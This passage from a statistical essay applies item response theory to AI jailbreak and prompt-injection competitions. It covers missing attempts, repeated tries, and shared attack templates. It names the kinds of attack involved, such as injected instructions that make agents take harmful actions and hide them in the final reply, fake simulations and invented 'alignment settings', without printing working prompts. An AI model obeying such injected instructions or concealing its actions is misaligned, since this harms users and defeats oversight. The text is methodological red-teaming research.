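At least half of Crucible's users tried no more than two challenges. Two challenges give at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 units of information about skill, so the standard error is at least 1/√0.5 = 1.41 logits, and a 95% interval is at least 5.5 logits wide. Within an interval that wide, a player's chance of solving a given challenge can range from 6% to 94%. A conditional fit could not use the roughly 688 users who solved nothing, which leaves at most 986 of the 1,674. The true number is probably far lower, because the fit would also exclude users who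 tried only one challenge or solved everything they tried.

The data can support more precise estimates of challenge difficulty (the columns) than of player skill (the rows). The standard error of the difficulty estimate could be as low as 0.07 logits for extractor, which has 831 users, and 0.39 even for popcorn, which has only 26. However, different groups of players tried different challenges.

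Two challenges, fragile and turtle, both have solve rates near 11%. Fragile asks players to find specially formatted inputs that the model handles badly, and turtle asks them to get an AI agent to run unauthorised commands. In log-odds, their solve rates are −2.12 and −2.04 respectively, so turtle looks very slightly easier. But turtle had a fifth as many users, and they may have been a stronger group. Assuming everyone within each group had the same skill, turtle would be 0.92 logits harder than fragile if its users were one logit more skilled than fragile's, and 1.08 logits easier if they were one logit less skilled. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* labels turtle hard and fragile medium, but it based those labels partly on observed success rates, so they are not independent evidence that turtle is harder.

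Results from users who tried both challenges could settle this, but the published totals don't show how many such users there were. Turtle had ten solvers, so at most ten people can have solved turtle and failed fragile. The standard error of a pairwise comparison would therefore be at least √(1/10) = 0.32 logits, however many people tried both.

Black Hat 2024 and GovTech Singapore 2024 both used Crucible for official competitions, and more users connected from Singapore (598) than from any other country. If the organisers of an event picked its challenges, then which challenges a player left untried depends partly on which event they attended. An analyst can account for this by giving each event's entrants a separate skill distribution, provided the log identifies them.

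### Why a cell is blank

If organisers assigned challenges at random, the blanks would carry no information and any fitting method could skip them. For tests where people choose their own questions, *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) cites two conditions that Bradlow and Thomas derived for ignoring the blanks. Given the recorded results, whether an item is left blank must not depend on (1) the result the person would have had or (2) the person's skill or the item's difficulty. A player who reads a challenge's description before deciding whether to open it may well violate both.

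How much harm this does depends on the reason for the blank and on the fitting method.

| Why the cell is blank | Conditional fit | Marginal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers assigned challenges at random | Sound | Sound |
| The player chose by general skill | Sound | Biased if it assumes one skill distribution for everyone |
| The player expected to fail this particular challenge | Biased | Biased |
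| The level was locked, or the player quit after failing | Breaks down | Sound if the assumed skill distribution is right |

Self-selection causes the least trouble when players choose challenges according to their general skill. Skill cancels in a conditional fit, so the fit isn't biased if a challenge drew mostly novices or mostly experts. A marginal fit is more easily biased, because it uses the same skill distribution for all players, whichever challenges they tried. If turtle's users had tried nothing else, a marginal fit would treat them as being as skilled on average as fragile's users, and would reproduce the raw comparison.

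Pena and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each chose 20 items out of 50. They fitted a standard Rasch model, which assumed that skill was normally distributed. When people chose at random, the largest error in any item's estimated difficulty was 0.73 logits. When they favoured items below their own skill level by 30 to 1, the largest error was 1.33 logits, although the average error stayed close to zero. Errors of this size are tolerable for most purposes, but each simulated person answered ten times as many items as Crucible's median user tried.

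The problem is worse when players choose a challenge because they expect to solve that particular one. Suppose 200 players have the same general skill, but 100 of them know a trick that helps with one challenge. Those 100 would solve it 80% of the time and the others 20%, so the true solve rate is 50%. If 90 of the players with the trick try the challenge and only 30 of the others do, the record shows 78 solves among 120 players, or 65%. The challenge looks 0.6 logits easier than it is. Neither fitting method can correct this, because the other columns don't show who knew the trick.

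Pena and colleagues also simulated this case. In one data set, people were ten times as likely to choose an item they would get right as one they would get wrong. The Rasch fit underestimated the difficulties so badly that none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. Two compulsory items were enough to correct the overall shift. A shift that is the same for every challenge would not change their order, but it would make all the defences look weaker relative to the players. In a competition, the shift probably varies between challenges, because some descriptions reveal more than others about what a challenge involves.

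People are not always good at predicting their own success. Pena and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Wainer and Thissen in which 225 students said which question of each pair they would rather answer, and then had to answer both. In one pair, 20% of the students preferred the much harder question but did far better on the easier one. The students who preferred the easier question outperformed them on both, so choosing the harder question was a sign of lower ability. We therefore shouldn't assume that turtle's users were experts just because turtle sounds difficult. A competition could copy the experiment by asking a random subset of players to rank the challenges and then attempt all of them.

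### Locked levels and quitting

Some games open a level only after the player has solved the one before. The recorded results then fully determine which entries are blank, so a marginal fit can ignore the blanks. Raw solve rates are still misleading, because only players who passed the early levels face the later ones. A conditional fit fails because nobody can solve level 2 without first solving level 1. Every player who solved only one of the two solved level 1, so the estimated gap in difficulty is infinite.

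A marginal fit gives finite answers, but they depend on how widely the analyst assumes skill to vary. Suppose half of all players solve level 1 and 64% of those solve level 2. If skill has a standard deviation of 1 logit, 59% of the players who passed level 1 would also pass a level of the same difficulty, so level 2 must be easier than level 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the figure is 70%, so level 2 must be harder. The analyst can't tell from the solve matrix which spread is right. When every player stops at the first level they fail, ten levels yield only ten pass rates, which are too few to estimate ten difficulties and a spread. The analyst needs outside evidence about the spread, such as results from the same players on challenges that were open to everyone.

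Voluntary quitting has similar effects. On Crucible, 182 users solved puppeteer3 and 242 tried puppeteer4. At least 60 people therefore tried puppeteer4 without having solved puppeteer3, so players didn't have to solve puppeteer3 first. Puppeteer4 has the higher solve rate, 62% against 54%, yet fewer people solved it. If everyone who tried puppeteer4 had also tried puppeteer3, then 94 people stopped in between. Which challenge is rated harder depends on how those 94 are treated. Leaving them out makes puppeteer4 0.32 logits easier than puppeteer3, while counting them as failures on puppeteer4 makes it 0.38 logits harder.

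The Hack The Box final provides better evidence about the teams that didn't try a challenge. Counting the 47 active teams that never launched the final as failures gives 74 solves from 217 teams, or log-odds of −0.66. Leaving them out gives 74 of 170, or −0.26, which makes the final look 0.4 logits easier. Bozdemir and colleagues report that all 124 teams with ten or more solves launched the final, so the 47 that didn't were all among the 93 teams with fewer. Of the 46 teams in that group that did launch it, one succeeded. If the other 47 had succeeded at the same rate, they would have added about one solve, for a total of 75 of 217 and log-odds of −0.64.

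Counting these blanks as failures is nearly right. A marginal fit would make the same kind of correction by estimating each team's skill from the other ten challenges. The correction could still be wrong if some strong players joined late and ran out of time.

On Crucible, the same rule of counting every blank as a failure would make pieceofcake look harder than extractor, with solve rates of 5% and 17%. Among people who tried each challenge, 95% solved pieceofcake and only a third solved extractor. Most of Crucible's blanks probably belong to people who never looked at the challenge.

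### Modelling the blanks

An analyst can model the blanks instead of choosing one rule for all of them. *Evaluation of student proficiency through a multidimensional finite mixture IRT model* (Bacci, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2016) studied universities where students decide when to sit each exam. It treated each exam as an item and gave each student two latent variables, an ability and a propensity to attempt exams. Both the grade and whether the student sat the exam then contribute to the estimate of ability. A competition has much the same structure, since players choose which challenges to try.

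The link between attempting an item and ability can differ from item to item. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) found in one application that the chance of answering depended significantly on ability mainly for mathematics items, and only weakly for logic and verbal comprehension items. Ignoring unanswered items changed the stability and accuracy of the difficulty estimates. Crucible might show a similar split if people without programming experience skip challenges that involve databases or shell commands but still try to persuade a chatbot to reveal a secret.

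These models still assume that, given a person's skill and propensity, whether they answer an item does not depend on whether they would have got it right. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, drops that assumption by using the Mislevy–Wu model, which adds a parameter for how strongly a blank depends on the unseen result. At one extreme of the parameter, people leave an item blank only when they would have got it wrong, so scoring every blank as wrong is correct. At zero, the unseen result has no effect on whether they answer.

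Robitzsch simulated 1,500 people and 20 items, with 10% of answers missing. When people left blanks only on items they would have got wrong, ignoring the blanks overestimated average ability by 0.16 standard deviations. When the answer they would have given had no effect on whether they left a blank, scoring blanks as wrong underestimated average ability by 0.14. Robitzsch also applied the models to the 2018 mathematics test of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. For most of the 45 countries, scoring blanks as wrong fitted the data better than assuming that the missing answer had no effect. Whether pupils left a blank depended much more on whether they would have been right for questions that required a written answer than for multiple choice. A jailbreak challenge is more like a written-answer question, since guessing rarely works, but PISA pupils had the question in front of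 them and most Crucible users probably didn't.

The better fit doesn't prove that players would have failed the challenges they left blank. The data never include the result in a blank cell, so any estimate of how blanks depend on that result rests on the assumed shapes of the curves. Robitzsch argues that fit should play only a minor part in choosing how to score blanks, and gives more weight to whether people can manipulate the rule. Manipulation is a direct concern on a leaderboard with prize money, because if organisers ignore blanks, players can protect a high skill estimate by skipping challenges they expect to fail. Counting blanks as failures removes that incentive, but it gives low estimates to players who only had time for a few challenges. A fixed set of compulsory challenges seems a fairer way to rank players than either rule. To estimate difficulty, an analyst can fit the model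 under both rules and report how much each challenge's estimate changes.

Timestamps can help explain why a player didn't try a challenge. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) separates omitted items, which a person skips before answering a later one, from items a person never reached because they had stopped. In a competition log, a player who passed over a challenge and then tried others probably chose to skip it, while a player whose last entry is on the second day probably stopped before considering the challenges they hadn't tried.

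Times are less useful as a direct measure of difficulty. In the Hack The Box event, the median time to a team's first solve was 13.6 hours from the start of the competition, but only about 19 minutes from the team's first launch. Most of the longer time is the wait before the team began. In *Introducing SOLVE*, Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI systems, describes a similar problem with security competitions in general. Teams decide whether and when to try a challenge, and points, priorities and time zones all affect the decision. Irregular proposes that experts judge difficulty from the challenge itself. On 16 challenges from one competition, its scores explained 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of solving teams. That is encouraging, but the number of solving teams also depends on which teams choose to try each challenge, and the scoring system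 covers only challenges whose code is open to the solver.

### Recovery from simulated records

Simulations that recover known skills from sparse data can make item response theory look more reliable than it is. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, which included the simulated security products described earlier, also varied the share of blanks from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5 logits. Across 150 combinations, the two-parameter model's ranking had an average correlation of at least 0.993 with the true ranking. Ranking by plain averages had a correlation of 0.81 in the security example.

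This test was easy for three reasons. The fitted model had also generated the data. The items each system faced were set in advance, so whether a result was missing never depended on what it would have been. Each filled cell in the security example also held 500 independent trials, so a product tested on three attacks had 1,500 results, enough for a standard error as low as 0.05 logits. A player who tries three challenges once each has only three results and a standard error of at least 1.15 logits.

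The paper warns that blanks may still bias the estimates if they depend on the unseen results, and it does not claim that real evaluations follow the model. Its result supports only the conclusion that a ranking can still be accurate when coverage depends on difficulty, provided every cell is precise and the model is right. A more relevant simulation for Crucible would leave 87% of cells blank, put one result in each of the others, and let players avoid challenges they expect to fail.

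### From attempts to solves

Crucible's success rate was 1.97% per attempt and 48.79% per user and challenge. Users made 32 attempts on average for each challenge they tried.

The success rate per attempt gives the most weight to the challenges people tried most often. Users made 55,201 attempts on brig1, a quarter of the total, and only 0.03% of those attempts succeeded. Without brig1, the overall success rate per attempt would be about 2.6%. One user made 37,698 attempts, while the median user made 18.

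Recall that if each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of a solve in K attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1.97% and K = 32.3, this gives 47%, close to the observed 48.79%. The agreement is a weak test because both figures come from the same successes, and the averages combine pieceofcake, where 28% of attempts succeed, with brig1.

Rearranging the formula shows how effort enters. Take logarithms of the chance of failure, change the sign, and take logarithms again:

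log(−log(1 − P)) = log K + log(−log(1 − p))

The left-hand side is the complementary log-log of P, an alternative to the logit. On this scale the number of attempts simply adds log K, so ten times as many attempts always add log 10 = 2.30. *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* describes an item response model built on the same scale. If the last term equals θ − b, the model for a solve becomes

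P = 1 − exp(−K exp(θ − b))

This model has a practical advantage over the Rasch model because it keeps the same form for any fixed number of attempts. If the Rasch model is exactly right for single attempts, it can't also be exactly right for the best of ten. The disadvantage is that a player's total number of solves is no longer a sufficient statistic for skill.

The table uses a 1% chance of success per attempt. In the last column, the chance still averages 1% but varies from cell to cell. It follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so most chances are close to zero and a few are much larger.

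| Attempts | Chance of a solve, same p everywhere | Logit | Complementary log-log | Chance of a solve, varying p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | −4.60 | −4.60 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | −2.25 | −2.30 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.55 | 0.01 | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.05 | 2.31 | 37.3% |

Under the constant-p model, the number of attempts can affect success much more than skill does. Automated sessions on Crucible averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, a difference equivalent to 4.1 units of skill. But the last column shows that this correction can be far too large, because once the easy cells are solved, further attempts go mostly into cells where success is very unlikely. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution for this reason, giving each harmful query its own chance of success.

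*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows this effect on real models. It sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under 49 text-generation settings of the target model. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the output more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. Two settings can therefore have the same success rate per attempt but very different solve rates.

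The paper also criticises a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The higher figure used the best of 392 responses per prompt, while the lower one used a single response. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model at a highly random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different automatic judge. A competition could use the same baseline by sending each target model the plain request a few hundred times. A solve is weak evidence of a player's skill if the plain request succeeds as easily.

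Repeated attempts also give an unreliable grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, 50 failures produce at least one false solve 39% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Crucible largely avoids false solves because it verifies each solve with a cryptographically signed token.

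### Success at each successive attempt

Recording K for every filled cell and adding log K to the model is not enough, because players stop when they succeed, so K is partly a result of skill and difficulty. If players each have a 10% chance per attempt and give up after 20 failures, about 88% of them solve the challenge, after 7.2 attempts on average, while everyone who fails has made 20. An analyst who compared K across players would conclude that extra attempts reduce the chance of success. Crucible's times show the same pattern, with a median of 22 minutes for solved challenges and 42 minutes for unsolved ones.

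Players may also read the target model's reply and change their approach, so the tenth attempt may have a better chance than the first. Or they may resend nearly the same prompt, in which case ten failures carry little more information than one. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which analyzes AI agents on coding tasks, explicitly assumes that attempts are independent and have one fixed probability of success. That assumption is reasonable for agents that start afresh each time, but hard to defend for people who have just seen an attack fail.

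The remedy is to model each attempt in turn. Lu, Fowler and Cheng (2025), in *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items*, build on a model by Tutz in which every attempt has its own Rasch curve. Write p₁ for the chance of success on the first attempt, p₂ for the chance on the second if the first failed, and so on. The probability that the first success comes at attempt u is

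(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pᵤ₋₁) pᵤ

For a player who gives up after u failures, the same product ends in (1 − pᵤ). Stopping after a success no longer biases the estimates, because the model uses only attempts the player made. Giving up doesn't bias them either, as long as the decision depends on the recorded failures and not on private knowledge about the next attempt.

Counting attempts uses evidence that the solve matrix discards. A player who solves a challenge on attempt 5 and one who solves it on attempt 200 both get a 1 in the matrix. If each player's chance per attempt is constant, the best estimates of those chances are 1 in 5 and 1 in 200, which are 3.9 logits apart. Similarly, the upper 95% limit on a player's chance per attempt is 63% after three failures and no solve, but only 1% after 300.

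Fitting a separate difficulty for each of several hundred attempts would require far too many parameters, so the analyst needs a simple rule for how the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. *Psychometrics of MOOCs*, a paper about online courses, describes a model by Abbakumov, Desmet and Van den Noortgate in which the logit of success rises with the attempt number, at a rate that differs between learners.

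The raw success rate at each attempt is a poor guide to that rate, because players who succeed stop trying, which changes the mix of players who remain. Suppose half the players have a 50% chance on every attempt and half have a 2% chance. The success rate is 26% on the first attempt, 18% on the second and 5% on the fifth, although each player's chance stays the same. Lu and colleagues describe the same change of population when people who know an answer leave the test early. The model therefore needs a term for how well each player suits each challenge, in addition to general skill. Without that term, the change in who remains will appear in the estimates as a decline in players' chances of success.

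Fitting such a model requires every attempt in order. Crucible stores these, but an analyst would have to drop any attempts after the first success in each record, because the log's 4,214 successful attempts include repeat successes in its 3,233 solved cells. Bozdemir and colleagues used launches of challenge environments as a stand-in for effort, but launches are unsuitable here because each can contain one prompt or hundreds.

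### Whether persistence is part of skill

Online homework provides some evidence on whether counting eventual success distorts estimates of skill. Kortemeyer (2014), in *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework*, fitted two-parameter models to 401 problems that 256 physics students could mostly retry without limit. As the analysis counted more attempts, the problems looked easier and discriminated better between students. Kortemeyer suggests that discrimination may have improved because good students are the ones who keep working.

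The students' estimated abilities hardly changed when all attempts were counted instead of only the first. Their similarity to abilities estimated from supervised exams was 0.67 with first attempts and 0.64 with all attempts, where 1 is perfect agreement. Giving partial credit for quicker solutions produced 0.66 and took almost a hundred times as much computing. So eventual success ranked students about as well as the other two methods, though none of them agreed closely with the exams. This result may not carry over to jailbreak records, because the students had hundreds of problems each and could not script thousands of attempts overnight.

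Whether to count persistence depends on what the estimate is for. A company that wants to know if determined attackers will eventually break its system should count it, because real attackers can be persistent too. If the company limits how many attempts an account can make, the relevant outcome is success within that limit. A comparison of two players' skill, or of two defences that attracted different amounts of effort, should keep persistence separate, because anyone with a script and some spare time can make more attempts.

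The sequential model allows this separation by giving each player a chance of success per attempt. A second latent variable, like the propensity in Bacci and colleagues' model, can then describe the player's persistence, or how long they keep trying. The two may well be correlated, because people who expect to succeed have more reason to continue. For strong players, persistence will be harder to estimate than the chance of success, because someone who solves most challenges within three attempts rarely shows how long they would have kept trying.

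## Shared tactics and the assumption of local independence

Players in a jailbreak competition can break local independence in three ways. They may reuse a template on several challenges, which links the results in one row of the matrix. They may share a solution with one another, which links the results in one column. In a series of levels, they may also learn something from one challenge that helps with the next. These breaches distort different estimates, so an analyst needs to know which has occurred.

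Psychometricians have mostly studied dependence between test items. *Detecting local item dependence* separates overlap, where two items share content or a way of solving them, from chains, where the answer to one item affects the answer to the next. Reusing a template is overlap, and a series of levels is a chain. Jin (2017) points out in *Modeling global and local person dependence for clustered samples in Rasch models* that dependence between people has received much less attention.

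### Template clusters in two competitions

The best evidence on templates comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest on Gray Swan's platform with a $40,000 prize pool. An indirect prompt injection is an attack hidden in material an AI agent reads while working, such as an e-mail or a web page. Players had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Players chose their own models and scenarios. The platform gave the models different names for each player, which would have made it harder for players to tell each other which model an attack had worked on.

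To find templates, the researchers turned the text of each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They linked attacks whose lists were very similar (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum) and kept linked groups that covered at least three scenarios. This gave five clusters:

| Kind of template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
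| Fake simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| False protocol document | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Formatted list of overriding rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented alignment settings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

If each pairing of a model and a scenario is a challenge, the largest cluster could account for up to 63 solves in one player's row. A Rasch fit would treat these solves as independent. The player may well be skilled, but the solves are much weaker evidence of it than the same number of independent solves would be.

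Each of the first four clusters came from a single user, which suggests that templates become widely used mainly because one player reuses them rather than because players copy each other. But the analysis was much better suited to finding reuse than copying. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate texts aimed at the same model and scenario, so the figures would not show that a player had pasted in someone else's solution unchanged. A solution shared for only one scenario could not form a cluster, because clusters had to cover three. The comparison of wording would also miss a player who borrowed an idea and rewrote it.

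The fifth cluster, with nine users, might reflect copying, though the paper warns that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques. Timestamps and messages between players could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither.

The five clusters contain only 117 attacks. That is 1.4% of the clustered set if the set is all the successful attacks, or 4.4% if it is the benchmark, a sample of 2,679 of them. The paper describes it both ways. Looser similarity is far more common. When the researchers sorted attempts into 27 general strategies, about half argued in some way that the harmful action was justified. Knowing a strategy this broad seems closer to skill than to having a template, though there is no sharp line between the two. In practice, they differ because having a template is little evidence of how an attacker would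 do on challenges where it doesn't work.

One player's habits can also affect the difficulty estimates in this contest, because the 50 most active users produced about 88% of the activity. Most models had only 130 to 160 users, spread over as many as 37 scenarios, so some model-scenario pairs probably had few players. For those pairs, a very active user with a good template could noticeably shift the estimate.

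*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found similar clusters in Gray Swan's larger Agent Red Teaming competition, which ran for four weeks in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of breaks, speed, and being the first to break a target. Players therefore had good reason to try a working template on every target and little reason to share it while prizes remained.

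The researchers linked only attacks on different scenarios and used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9. Each cluster they plotted covers at least five scenarios and two models. One template with a slot for the harmful request broke the rules in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A player with only that template could therefore solve more than half of the challenges on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The paper doesn't report how many users contributed to each cluster, so we can't tell whether the same users reused the templates or others copied them.

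Neither paper measures how often players pass solutions to each other. In the SaTML 2024 data, individual users made 747 solves, which fall to 610 when each team is counted only once per defence. Users can therefore have copied at most 137 solves (18%) from a team-mate who had already broken the same defence. The true number is probably lower, since some team-mates would have found their own solutions. Copying between teams could be more or less common.

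### A template that a fifth of the players know

Suppose that all players are equally skilled and that half of them solve each of two challenges. If the results were independent, 25% would solve both. Now suppose that 20% of the players know a template that always works on both challenges. The other 80% have a 37.5% chance on each challenge, independently, which keeps both solve rates at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 50%. The share of players who solve both is

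0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375² = 0.3125

or 31.25%. This exceeds the independent rate by 0.0625. Dividing by 0.25, the variance of a single result, gives a correlation of 0.25. Since everyone has the same skill, none of this correlation comes from skill, and psychometricians call it a residual correlation.

If the template works on five such challenges, the number of solves varies more from player to player than the Rasch model allows. Its variance is larger by a factor called the design effect:

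1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2

The five challenges therefore carry as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The Rasch formula gives a standard error of 0.89 logits for a player's skill, but the correct figure is √2 times as large, or 1.26. The template also raises the share of players who solve all five challenges to 20.6%, from the 3.1% expected if results were independent.

A less reliable template produces weaker dependence. If the template works 70% of the time on each challenge, and the other players' chance is 45%, each challenge's solve rate is still 50% but the residual correlation falls to 0.04. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally broken, many did not work again. But a player with unlimited attempts can resend a template until it succeeds, so dependence is likely to be stronger in competitions that don't limit attempts.

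### Which estimates suffer

In the item response model, skill is the only explanation for a player doing well on several challenges. In the example, the players are all equally skilled, but because of the correlation of 0.25, a marginal Rasch fit would give an estimated standard deviation of skill of about 1.3 logits.

Reliability is overestimated for the same reason. It is the share of the variation in players' totals that reflects lasting differences between them instead of chance. Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability, would be 0.625 for the five challenges, even though the players are equally skilled and the only lasting difference between them is whether they know the template.

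Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) studied this problem in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, using two reading tests built from four testlets, which are groups of related questions, such as those on the same passage. The usual calculation, which ignores the grouping, substantially overstated reliability. *Detecting local item dependence* notes that it can also understate reliability. That could happen in a competition if the hours a player spends on one challenge leave less time for another, making results on the two challenges negatively related.

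The shared template distorts the discrimination estimates most. Suppose the competition has six further challenges on which the template is useless. Since the players are equally skilled, only the template makes a player's results correlate across challenges. A two-parameter fit would give the five challenges that share the template a discrimination of about 1.3 and the other six a discrimination near zero. The fitted "skill" would be knowledge of the template. In real data skill also varies, so the fitted scale would mix skill with knowledge of the template.

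The order of difficulty is more reliable. Half the players still solved each challenge, and if players work alone, each column still contains independent results from different people. The distances between difficulties are less reliable because the marginal fit has overestimated the spread of skill. Two challenges with solve rates of 50% and 73% are one logit apart for equally skilled players, but the fit would put them about 1.26 logits apart. A template that works on only some challenges will also make those look easier than the rest. That result is correct for a company that wants to know how often attackers of this kind succeed, but misleading about how hard the challenges would be for players without the template.

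### Levels that prepare for one another

A player who breaks one level may learn how the next is likely to behave, so results on different levels can be dependent even when no level is locked.

Ackerman (1987), in *The Robustness of LOGIST and BILOG IRT Estimation Programs*, simulated 400 to 1,200 people taking a 40-question mathematics test. In the first eight questions, each result depended partly on the one before, and two weights, α and β, controlled the strength of that dependence. If P is a person's chance of getting a question right when results are independent, the chance of a right answer after a wrong one is αP, and the chance of a wrong answer after a right one is β(1 − P). When both weights are 1, the results are independent, and when both are 0, every result repeats the previous one.

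Ackerman then fitted the two-parameter model by both joint and marginal likelihood. These are the average errors from the joint fit with 1,200 people:

| Estimate | No dependence | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, questions in the chain | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.25 |
| Discrimination, other questions | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Difficulty, questions in the chain | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Difficulty, other questions | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

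The errors were mostly in the chain. Discrimination estimates there were too high, and difficulty estimates moved closer together. Under strong dependence, the estimated difficulties in the chain had a correlation of −0.09 with the true ones, so even their order was lost. Ability estimates stayed fairly accurate. Their correlation with the estimates from independent data fell only from 0.95 to 0.90 as dependence increased, but 32 of the 40 questions were outside the chain. A competition with eleven challenges, eight of them levels of one game, would have only three other challenges to help keep its skill estimates accurate.

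All of these data sets passed a standard test of fit for the two-parameter model, so an analyst who checked only the overall fit would have missed even the strong dependence.

Chains don't always make later challenges look easier. In *Effects of Local Item Dependence on the Fit and Equating Performance*, Yen (1984) found that dependent items tended to be difficult and discriminating when they built on skills from easier items. The Hack The Box final may be such an item, and some of its apparent discrimination may come from techniques that players learned from the other ten challenges.

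### Tests on pairs of challenges

Yen introduced Q3, still the most widely reported test for local dependence. The analyst fits the model, then calculates a residual for every filled cell by subtracting the predicted chance of a solve from the actual result (1 or 0). Q3 for two challenges is the correlation between their residuals across the players who tried both. A large positive value means players who did unexpectedly well on one challenge also tended to do unexpectedly well on the other.

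Q3 is slightly negative on average even when the results are independent, because the analyst estimates each player's skill from the same results. If a player solved more challenges than expected, the skill estimate rises until the residuals balance. With L challenges, the average Q3 is about −1/(L − 1). *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, in the manual for the Rasch program Winsteps, cites Yen's suggestion of adding 1/(L − 1) to Q3 to correct for this. For eleven challenges, the correction is 0.1.

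Q3 is useless for players who tried very few challenges, which rules out at least half of Crucible's users. If a player tried only two, their residuals are exactly opposite, so Q3 would be −1 whatever the player knew.

There is little agreement on what counts as a large Q3 value. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found published cut-offs ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. The most common is 0.2, often credited to Chen and Thissen, but *A Q3-Based Permutation Test for Assessing Local Independence* (2016) calls it arbitrary. Christensen and colleagues simulated 10,000 independent data sets for each of 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other conditions, and no single cut-off suited them all. They recommend treating a pair's value as a sign of dependence if it is more than 0.2 above the average for all pairs. In their simulations, pairs of independent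 items were unlikely to be more than 0.3 above that average.

A rough calculation supports the 0.2 rule for a competition of Hack The Box's size. With 217 players and independent results, the largest of the 55 correlations between pairs of its 11 challenges would be more than 0.21 above the average about 5% of the time. With 100 players, 0.21 becomes 0.31, so smaller events need a higher cut-off. An analyst who already suspects a particular pair, for example because both challenges use the same guardrail, can test that pair alone with a much lower cut-off.

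The simulation approach also works for a single data set. Christensen and colleagues reanalysed teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine items about hyperactivity. The highest residual correlation was 0.34, between blurting out answers and having trouble waiting for a turn. They then simulated locally independent data from the estimated skills and difficulties. The highest residual correlation exceeded 0.24 in only 1% of the simulated data sets, so the observed 0.34 was evidence of real dependence. A competition analyst could do the same, leaving the same cells blank in the simulated data as in the real records.

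Q3 becomes less sensitive as a template works on more challenges. The table extends the earlier example to a competition with eleven challenges, each with a 50% solve rate.

| Challenges on which the template works | Q3 for two of them | Average Q3 over all pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| 11 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Comparison with the average detects a template that works on two challenges, but a fixed cut-off of 0.2 does not. Both rules miss a template that works on five. If the template works on all eleven, the results are identical to those without a template, because the estimate of skill includes the template's effect. The templates that work on the most challenges do the most damage and are the hardest to detect this way.

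Ackerman's results are consistent with this. With medium dependence, Q3 for the eight questions in the chain was only 0.10 to 0.16. With strong dependence and 1,200 people, it was 0.25 in the joint fit but 0.12 in the marginal fit, where higher discrimination estimates absorbed more of the dependence.

Chen and Thissen (1997), in *Local Dependence Indexes for Item Pairs Using Item Response Theory*, offer two alternatives, called X² and G². Both compare the number of players who solved both challenges, only one, or neither with the numbers the fitted model predicts. If O is an observed count and E an expected one, then

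X² = Σ (O − E)² / E  and  G² = 2 Σ O log(O / E)

Under independence, both indices closely follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 occur about 5% of the time. For 200 players in the first example, the model predicts 50 in each of the four groups. The actual counts are 62.5 who solved both, 62.5 who solved neither, 37.5 who solved only A, and 37.5 who solved only B. X² is therefore 12.5 and G² is 12.6. If the analyst tests all 55 pairs in a competition, the cut-off should rise to about 11, which both indices still exceed. These figures assume that the players' skills are fixed as equal in the model. If the skills were estimated instead, the estimates would absorb part of the dependence, as they do with Q3.

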